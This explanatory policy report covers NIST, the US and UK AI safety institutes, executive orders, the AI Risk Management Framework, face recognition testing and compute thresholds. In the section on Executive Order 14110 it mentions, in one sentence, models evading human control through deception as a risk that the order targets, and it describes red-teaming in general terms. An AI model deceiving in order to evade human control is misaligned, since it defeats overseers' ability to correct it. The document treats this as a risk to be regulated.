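# National AI policy priorities and the roles of NIST and the AI safety institutes

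## What NIST and AI safety institutes can and cannot do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency inside the US Department of Commerce. It maintains the references that American laboratories use to check their instruments, writes guidance on topics such as computer security, and since 2023 has housed a center that tests advanced AI models. That center is one of several AI safety institutes around the world. These government bodies test frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose AI models) and study their risks, but most of them cannot give companies orders.

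The US center, called the AI Safety Institute from 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The US government has officially called AI "super intelligence" since 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the older term, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records.

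### Evaluation, standard-setting and oversight

Suppose a new model might help an intruder break into a company's computer network. Evaluation is the structured testing of what a system can do or how it behaves, such as running the model on a practice network and recording how far it gets. Standard-setting means deciding how such a test should run, so that two laboratories get the same result for the same model, or how a developer should build the safeguards. Oversight begins when an authority decides that a model with a certain result must not be released without safeguards, and can punish a company that ignores the decision.

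An evaluator needs skilled staff and access to the model. A standards body needs a procedure whose results outsiders will accept, and an overseer needs legal power, which in the United States comes mostly from Congress or a state legislature. No federal agency combines these three roles for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, where it sets safety standards, checks designs against them and can ground a type that fails.

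NIST conducts evaluations and helps others write standards. It does not oversee industry, and Congress never intended it to. Congress founded the agency in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany, which put American manufacturers at a disadvantage, according to CWDS's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, a page on a California state website. NIST describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency" with a mission to promote innovation and industrial competitiveness. Serving industry was therefore its original purpose, long before the current administration.

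The center inside NIST also relies on voluntary cooperation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of AI models in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, conducting unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The list includes no power to demand a model, delay one or fine anyone. The center is also responsible for both evaluating American AI and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

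Access is the weak point of this arrangement. The center can test an open-weight model without asking, because the developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download, but it can test an unreleased commercial model only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for no public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. A tester that needs a developer's consent also has a reason to soften its criticism, since a company that dislikes a published result can decline the next test.

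### How a voluntary document gains force

NIST guidelines do not bind private companies by themselves, but a regulator can cite one in a rule, an agency can write one into a purchase contract, and a large company can require its suppliers to follow one. Federal agencies are bound more directly. Under FISMA, the federal information security statute, they must follow minimum requirements that NIST writes for the government's own computers, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

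The Cybersecurity Framework of February 2014 followed several of these routes. President Barack Obama had told NIST in Executive Order 13636 to work with industry on a voluntary framework for protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and the energy supply. NIST staff held meetings across the country for a year and drew on existing standards. The framework groups security work under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), which companies use to work out where they are exposed and what to do about it. Each company chooses its own controls.

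Two years later, NIST's *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success* cited an estimate by the research company Gartner that 30 percent of US organizations used the framework, with 50 percent projected by 2020. Users included Bank of America, Apple, Intel and the insurer AIG, and the Italian government based national guidelines on it. NIST was praising its own product, but the list of users is still good evidence that the framework was adopted.

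A 2016 survey, which JD Supra reported, asked 338 IT and security professionals about the reasons for adopting the framework, and they could evidently give more than one. Seventy percent considered it best practice, 29 percent said that a business partner required it, and 28 percent said that a federal contract did. For a sizable minority, a document with no legal force of its own had become a condition of doing business. Adoption figures don't show whether the adopters suffered fewer break-ins.

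Governments later gave agencies and companies legal reasons to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. In 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required federal agencies to use it. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 lets a company sued over a data breach defend itself by showing that its security program reasonably conforms to the framework or to another on the statute's list. The evidence about insurers is weaker. An insurer can ask applicants whether they follow the framework and price policies accordingly, but AIG's own use of the framework doesn't show that AIG did this.

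NIST has revised its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework twice, in 2018 and 2024. According to Gartner's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, the 2024 version extended the scope from critical infrastructure to organizations of every type and size and added a sixth heading, govern. NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk is also voluntary.

### Who writes a consensus standard

Strictly speaking, the Cybersecurity Framework is a guideline, not a standard. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), written by NIST staff, makes this distinction using the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". NIST's guidelines do not go through that process. For example, the US center has a draft on how to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without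 it. Outsiders can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027, but NIST decides what goes into it.

*OMB Circular A-119* (2016), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines the consensus procedure for federal purposes. Any interested party may take part, and no single interest may dominate. Participants get notice of meetings, time to study drafts, a fair way of settling disputes and a right to appeal on procedural grounds. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. OMB also warned agencies that fees and modes of participation can hinder small firms and public interest groups. Companies that can spare the staff may in practice control a process that is formally open to everyone.

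Federal agencies must use such standards in purchasing and regulation rather than ones the government writes for itself, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses a government-written standard instead must explain why in a report sent through NIST. NIST coordinates this work across the government but has no control over the other agencies, according to *U.S. Standards System*.

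A regulator can make a standard binding by incorporating it by reference, which means naming the document in a regulation instead of copying out its text. Companies must then comply with a document that a private committee drafted and a private body may own the copyright to. Conformity assessment, the process of checking that they comply, can consist of laboratory testing, inspection, certification by an outside body, or a supplier's own declaration. The Office of Management and Budget expressed no preference among these methods, so a developer may be allowed to assess its own product even when the standard is binding.

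For AI the main international forum is SC 42, a subcommittee that dates from 2017. It belongs to JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO describes the path of a text as follows:

1. National standards bodies vote for three months on whether to start. A simple majority of the participating members must approve, and at least five must nominate experts.
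2. A working group of experts drafts the text. They act as independent experts and not as delegates of their countries.
3. The committee's members comment and vote on successive drafts until they reach consensus.
4. All ISO members can vote on the resulting draft, over three months. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favor it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.
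5. The final text faces a two-month yes-or-no vote with the same thresholds, and ISO then publishes it.

The three ballots with fixed periods add up to eight months, not counting drafting or a second attempt after a failed vote. Leading AI developers release new models more often than every eight months.

Each participating country has one vote in JTC 1, so the United States has the same vote as China, Russia or Luxembourg. *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists 35 participating members, 65 observers and more than 4,500 experts. ANSI, a private organization, casts the American vote and runs the secretariats of JTC 1 and SC 42. INCITS, an industry committee, administers the group that advises on American positions in SC 42, according to an ANSI directory (2025). In its 2024 plan for AI standards, NIST described the federal government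 as "just one among many participants" in a system that the private sector leads. A government that wants a particular AI standard can pay for the underlying research, send experts and try to persuade the other participants, but it cannot dictate the text.

### Orders, plans, budgets and statutes

Governments set the priorities of bodies like NIST with several tools, some much easier to undo than others. The fastest is an executive order, which the president signs without a vote in Congress. It directs federal agencies and has the force of law as long as it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president.

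A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) traces an example through four presidencies. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. President Joe Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, lasted less than fifteen months, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* explains that Congress can also override an order by statute if the order rests on a power that Congress delegated, but not if it rests on a power that belongs to the president alone.

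An action plan often follows an executive order. In Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave advisers 180 days to submit a plan. Such a plan ranks aims and assigns tasks, but it has no legal force of its own, and the White House can let it lapse without an announcement.

A president cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated, so an executive order can give agencies new work without new funds. For example, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, made the Treasury responsible for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in the 2027 fiscal year. Because Congress normally sets agency budgets each year, it can also withhold money from a program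 without repealing anything.

A procurement rule relies on the government's purchasing power, so it affects only companies that want to sell to the government. The executive branch can usually rewrite such a rule, though this takes longer than signing an executive order.

Passing or repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. Congress wrote the preference for consensus standards into law in 1995, and the budget office kept it when it rewrote its circular two presidents later. The notice about unions, by contrast, changed each time the presidency changed parties. NIST also rests on an act of Congress, as Counsel Stack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* sets out, so a president can redirect much of its work but cannot abolish it by order.

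### A 30-day test and three aims

American presidents have wanted AI policy to promote innovation (new systems soon), competitiveness (American companies ahead of foreign ones, especially Chinese ones), and safety. The same work often serves all three aims, as when a reliable measurement shows buyers which product works and developers which flaw to fix, but the aims conflict when a test takes time.

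Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), for example, concerns "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organizations that the developer and the government select for early access. During that time, officials can learn what the model could do to a hospital's or a bank's network before criminals get hold of it. But the developer earns nothing from the model in the meantime, and foreign rivals don't have to wait. The delay also has a safety downside, because the partners are supposed to use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses, and they start up to a month later.

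The length of the review window appears to be a compromise. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order contains no estimate of how long an adequate test takes. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks and that developers might decline to take part. The public can wait more than 30 days, because general release usually follows the partners' phase, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

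In the same order, Trump ruled out reading its provisions on frontier models as authorizing a mandatory license. A developer can therefore refuse the test and release its model. Lawyers still told developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, as in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). TechTarget questioned whether the review would stay voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts. Some federal contracts had already required suppliers to adopt the Cybersecurity Framework, which is also voluntary.

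## 2019 to 2024: NIST writes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The work goes back to an executive order on American leadership in AI that President Trump signed in February 2019.

### From an order to a statute

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" America's scientific, technological and economic leadership in AI. Safety appeared in the order mostly as a way to get more AI into use. Agencies were to reduce barriers to safe testing and deployment so that new industries could form and existing ones could adopt the technology. The order's five principles also included public trust and civil liberties.

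NIST had 180 days to write a plan for how federal agencies should help develop technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. The plan had to identify the standards the government needed most and the standards organizations agencies should join to give the United States a leading role. NIST finished the plan in August 2019. It dealt with participation in standards committees, so it gave buyers no way to judge a particular AI system.

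The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defense bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto, according to *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, from the law firm Wiley. The act's section on NIST, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, gave the agency two years to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" with companies and other public bodies. The framework had to include case studies, practices for assessing and reducing risks, and definitions of properties such as safety and fairness that apply across all sectors. It could not require anyone to use a specific product.

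Congress authorized $64 million for the framework and NIST's other AI work in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, for a total of about $391 million over five years. NIST receives this money only if Congress also appropriates it.

### How NIST measured face recognition

By then NIST had been measuring one kind of AI, face recognition software, for years. The software converts each photo into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

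Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, examined whether these errors are more common for some groups. They tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. NIST ran the algorithms as developers submitted them, without retraining or adjusting them.

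In one experiment, the team set each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people's mugshots produced a false match. They then used the same threshold to compare 442,019 immigration photos with 441,517 photos of other people, for a total of 195 billion pairs. The immigration photos carried no information on race, so the team used country of birth instead, limited to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. When one algorithm compared different people of the same sex and country, it produced 4.6 false matches per 100,000 comparisons for Polish faces and 240 per 100,000 for Vietnamese faces, about fifty times as many.

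Across the study, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, where most others did badly, which suggests that training data matters. But Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, and they used no surveillance video or photos from the internet.

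Police often search a large database for one face, and a false positive can lead to a false accusation. Price (2019) reported in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that such searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots produced more false positives for African American women. Not every algorithm had this problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

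The Security Industry Association (2020) read the numbers differently, pointing out that only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 percent for any demographic group in the mugshot data. But 1 percent is a generous limit, since the target rate in the experiment with immigration photos was 0.003 percent. Customs and Border Protection also defended its use of facial recognition, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*.

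NIST had given every developer the same test, reported both kinds of error, and published more than 1,200 pages of charts with results for each algorithm. Developers who enter the program must let NIST publish their results, a requirement that Anthropic and OpenAI did not face in their later agreements with the agency. The published results let buyers compare products and gave developers a reason to improve. NIST did not say how large a difference between groups was too large. According to Grother and colleagues, nobody had ever formally specified this for any biometric application.

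### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST consulted on the risk framework through a formal request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two drafts. The result, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is for organizations in any industry that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. A rare error that kills a patient and a common one that wastes a minute of a nurse's time can both be serious risks. NIST gives no formula for calculating risk from the two. Consequences can also be positive, so managing risk includes looking for benefits.

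NIST then lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- Valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it under the expected conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists attacks, and it recovers from unexpected events or at least fails gracefully.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which they often need to seek redress.
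- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached a decision and what the output means for them.
- Privacy-enhanced: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: its developers and users deal with discrimination, whether it comes from the data, from institutions or from human judgment.

These characteristics can conflict. A technique that protects patients' privacy can make a model less accurate when data is scarce, and the loss of accuracy may affect some groups more than others. NIST advises organizations to document such tradeoffs but does not rank the characteristics. It leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment.

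### The four functions

The framework's core divides risk management into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as a documented test or a clear line of responsibility.

| Function | Purpose | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Prepare the organization | 1. Policies and procedures for AI risk; 2. Clear responsibilities and trained staff; 3. Workforce diversity and defined human oversight roles; 4. A culture of considering and communicating risk; 5. Engagement with outsiders; 6. Risks from suppliers' software and data |
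| Map | Understand the system and its setting | 1. Context and purpose; 2. Type of system; 3. Capabilities, benefits and costs; 4. Risks and benefits of all components; 5. Effects on people and society |
| Measure | Test and track | 1. Methods and metrics; 2. Evaluation of the trustworthy characteristics; 3. Tracking of risks over time; 4. Feedback on whether the measurements work |
| Manage | Decide and respond | 1. Priorities and responses; 2. Ways to increase benefits and reduce harm; 3. Suppliers' risks and benefits; 4. Monitoring, recovery and communication |

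Govern applies throughout. NIST expects most users to turn next to Map and then to Measure or Manage, but they can work in any order and use only some of the categories. The Playbook, a voluntary online companion, suggests actions for each outcome. Organizations can also write profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular use such as hiring, or compare current practice with a target. The third Govern category became politically contentious, and in July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

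For example, a hospital might want to buy a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Under Govern, the hospital would make an executive responsible for the decision, add the model to its inventory of AI systems, train the nurses and plan for a failure at the supplier. It would also set its risk tolerance by deciding that the model may miss no more than 5 percent of urgent cases.

Under Map, the hospital writes down what the model is for. It will advise nurses, who make the final decision, and it will not rank children, because the supplier trained it on adults. Staff compare the expected benefit, shorter waits, with the harm if a patient having a heart attack is left waiting. They also ask patients and emergency doctors what could go wrong. The hospital now knows enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead.

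Under Measure, the hospital tests the model on the records of 10,000 past visits, 1,000 of them urgent. The model misses 40 of the urgent cases, or 4 percent, while the nurses had missed 60. But among the 100 urgent patients who spoke little English, the model misses 12 and the nurses had missed 8. A gap of four patients could easily be due to chance, so the hospital reports the uncertainty, as NIST recommends, and collects more data. NIST also recommends involving outside assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, but the hospital can follow the framework without hiring an outside auditor.

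Under Manage, the hospital decides whether to deploy. NIST lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The hospital chooses mitigation. Until the hospital has better evidence, nurses will work without the model when they assess patients who speak little English. The hospital also documents the remaining risk, monitors errors, gives patients a way to appeal, and assigns someone to switch the model off if it performs badly.

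This is a sensible process, and a hospital that skipped it could easily have missed the language problem. But the hospital chose the 5 percent limit itself, and decided whether to apply it to the whole population, where the model passes, or to each group, where it fails. A second hospital could set a limit of 15 percent, complete the same steps and deploy the model for everyone.

### What the Generative AI Profile added

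The 2023 framework covers AI in general, and NIST wrote most of it before ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass audience. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told NIST to write a companion for systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST published it in July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*.

The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Some concern misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and abusive sexual images. Others arise in ordinary use. If the hospital added a chatbot to summarize patient records, for example, it would risk confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a model presents confidently. A wrong summary could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. The remaining risks are violent or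 hateful content, privacy violations, environmental damage, bias, excessive reliance on AI, intellectual property violations and opaque supply chains.

The profile suggests more than 200 actions for managing these risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). NIST ties each action to a subcategory of the framework. Under the subcategory on risk tolerance, before building a highly capable model, a developer should plan how to test it for weapons-related and offensive cyber capabilities. It should also have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. Other actions include protecting whistleblowers and obtaining independent evaluations in proportion to the risk.

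The profile also explains red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems probe a model for flaws, often before release. NIST cautions that results depend on the testers' expertise and that laboratory tests may not predict what happens in real use. It found no formal channels for reporting AI incidents and encourages organizations to record and share information about incidents.

NIST limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. It cited research in which language models offered minimal help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine provides. Relying on existing evidence made the profile easier to defend when it appeared, but it also tied the advice to the models of early 2024, which makes it less useful to developers who want to prepare for new dangers before there is evidence of them.

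### Evidence of use

NIST describes the framework's reception as exceptionally good and says that public and private organizations in the United States and abroad are adopting it or drawing on it, but it gives no numbers. For the older Cybersecurity Framework, NIST could cite an outside estimate of adoption after two years. A more specific sign of use is the State Department's release of its own risk management profile on AI and human rights, which NIST notes on its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025).

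State legislatures have given organizations a stronger reason to use the framework. Colorado's AI Act, as signed in May 2024, offered a defense to a company that found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, as long as the company otherwise complied with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Texas passed a law in 2025 that protects a company if it discovers its own violation through internal review while substantially complying with the Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

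Texas passed its law after President Trump had revoked the order behind the profile. NIST now marks that order as rescinded on its list of AI mandates. The revocation did not cancel the profile, and a state law can keep it in use whatever the White House does. The main framework is even more secure because it is based on the 2020 act.

Under these laws, a judge can check whether a company kept an inventory and documented its tests, but it is much harder to decide whether the company "complied" with a framework that lets each user choose the relevant outcomes and set its own limits.

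Adoption also does not show that AI systems became safer. When NIST released the framework, it left for later the work of evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including how to measure improvements in trustworthiness. It encouraged users to check whether their risk management had improved, and scheduled a formal review for no later than 2028.

### Outcomes without thresholds

The main objection to the framework is that it cannot show that a system is safe enough. One subcategory under Measure calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". But the organization sets that tolerance under Govern and Map, so a careless company can meet the requirement by setting a higher tolerance. NIST comes closest to setting its own limit when it says that development and deployment should stop if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks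 are present. But it does not define "severe" or "catastrophic" numerically, and the organization decides whether the condition applies.

NIST set no general threshold for AI risk because, it argues, acceptable risk depends on the use. A 4 percent failure rate is very good for a film recommender, but missing 4 percent of urgent patients is a grave matter. No single number fits both, and Congress had asked for definitions that work across sectors. NIST advises organizations to follow the limits that their regulators or professions have already set, and to define reasonable ones where none exist. In 2023 it also acknowledged that experts did not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, and warned that people can game or oversimplify a metric, so a premature threshold might have encouraged companies to optimize for a bad test.

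This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but a much weaker one against thresholds for particular uses, which NIST could have suggested in profiles without making them binding. The Generative AI Profile could have suggested thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities, but it advised organizations to "establish minimum thresholds" themselves and review them before approving deployment. The 2020 act had also called for case studies, which could have shown how a real organization chose its limits, but the 2023 document contains none.

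Better measurement, the subject of NIST's testing guidance of 2025 and 2026, would solve only part of the problem. In the face recognition study, NIST had precise, comparable error rates for 189 algorithms, but an industry association and a government agency could still defend the technology after seeing the results because no authority had decided what difference in error rates was acceptable. Similarly, the invented hospital can use the framework to discover that its model misses 12 of 100 urgent patients who speak little English, but a health regulator would still have to decide whether that is too many.

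## 2023 and 2024: The Biden order, the first safety institutes and their first tests

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months before NIST published its voluntary risk framework. The chatbot's sudden popularity led presidents and prime ministers to take up AI safety. By the end of 2024, the US government had ordered developers to report on their largest models and had tested two commercial models before their release.

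### The commitments of July 2023

The White House began with voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which it announced on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to treat their models' weights (the trained parameters) as core intellectual property, work on watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their systems could do and where people should not use them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

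They also promised red-teaming for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, both by their own staff and by what the White House called "independent experts." WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that many AI companies already red-teamed their models, so the promise mostly made an existing practice public. Nobody set a passing score or assigned an agency to check, and each company could decide what counted as an adequate test.

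### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Safety and security came first among its eight principles, unlike in Trump's 2019 order. The other seven covered competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls for testing AI systems and reducing their risks "before they are put to use".

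NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to complete most of its tasks:

- write the generative AI companion to its risk framework
- write a similar companion to its guidance on secure software development
- start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biology
- write guidelines that developers could use for red-teaming
- help make test environments available

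The Department of Energy had a parallel assignment to build tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological threats in model outputs.

Biden also wanted to make some of NIST's voluntary advice binding. The Department of Homeland Security was to work the risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Once the guidelines were complete, the responsible agencies, coordinated by White House officials, had 240 days to take steps to mandate all or part of them. Each industry's regulators, not NIST, would have enforced them.

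The order imposed one duty directly on AI developers. Companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights against theft and tampering, and how the models had performed in red-teaming. Until NIST finished its red-teaming guidance, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run, so Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) overstated the order's effect by describing it as codifying the July commitments. Companies also didn't need permission to train or release anything.

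The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president manage industrial supply for national defense. Trump had used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase the production of medical goods. The act also lets the government demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the country's defense.

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies concerned on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which would also cover plans for the following six months. It argued that military suppliers increasingly depended on AI, so the government had to know which models were available, reliable and secure (Federal Register, 2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, had given a more ambitious reason in an interview in January. He said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe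 before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024).

The department's argument fits the statute better than Buchanan's. A confidential report could inform officials about a dangerous model, but the reporting duty did not let them keep it off the market, and nobody had defined the standard a model had to meet.

### What 10^26 operations means

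Biden's order was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, were trained on broad data, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

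But nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, and the government wanted to hear about planned models too. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty therefore applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then requires a second pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

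6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Training one of the largest openly available models of its time therefore took only 38 percent of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Meta would have had to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. The order covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and connections of over 100 gigabits per second between the machines. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs use only part of the theoretical capacity, and at 40 percent the same number of operations would take 29 days. The Commerce Department's proposed rule kept the 10^20 and 10^26 figures but raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second, according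 to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

Training compute was an attractive proxy for danger because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, and an agency can compare the figure they report with their chips and electricity bills. Larger training runs had also generally produced more capable models. And the threshold was so high that universities and small companies could not afford to cross it.

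Compute has large gaps as a measure of danger, though. Better data or a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a little extra training can add a harmful skill to a finished model. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, does better when it spends more time reasoning about a question, and the training count leaves that computation out. A small specialized model can also be dangerous in its own field, so Biden's order lowered the threshold a thousandfold, to 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

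The order used compute to decide which companies to question, which was reasonable. Compute would have been a much worse basis for deciding which models to ban.

### Bletchley and the two institutes

The British government had started earlier, announcing £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models in April 2023. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the group. The taskforce, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, recruited AI researchers into government and began to build its own tests.

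Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A smaller group of governments, without China, also made a legally non-binding agreement with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), the first such institute.

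Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart, US AISI, in London on the first day of the summit. Biden's order, issued two days earlier, had assigned the work on testing to the commerce secretary and NIST. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST, though neither the order nor Congress had created one. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) dates the institute's launch to February 2024, when it also got its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser.

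Neither institute had a statute of its own, so either government could reshape or close its institute without a vote in the legislature. Neither could compel a developer to cooperate. In other respects the British institute was far ahead:

| | UK AISI | US AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Early money | £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce and institute | Up to $10 million from Congress for the 2024 fiscal year |
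| Staff in spring 2024 | More than 30 technical staff | A director and a small leadership team, with five senior appointments in April |
| First access to unreleased models | Voluntary cooperation after Bletchley | Written agreements with two companies in August 2024 |

The British funding covered more than one year, so the annual gap was smaller than the table suggests, but still large. The US institute could draw on NIST's experience and on a consortium of more than 200 organizations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported that the consortium's members included Meta, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Companies whose models the institute might test were therefore also helping it work out how to test them.

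The US and UK governments agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, and UK AISI shared its test results with US AISI under the agreement.

### Draft guidance on misuse

US AISI published its first draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), on 26 July 2024, the deadline in Biden's order. The guidance covers the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for example by developing weapons, attacking computer networks or producing sexual images of children. NIST's other documents cover accidents and bias.

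The draft has seven objectives, which follow the order of a model's development and deployment. A developer first anticipates how people might misuse the planned model and makes a plan to manage the risk. It protects the weights from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards. It then measures the risk, makes sure the safeguards are adequate before deployment, watches for misuse afterwards and tells the public what it has done.

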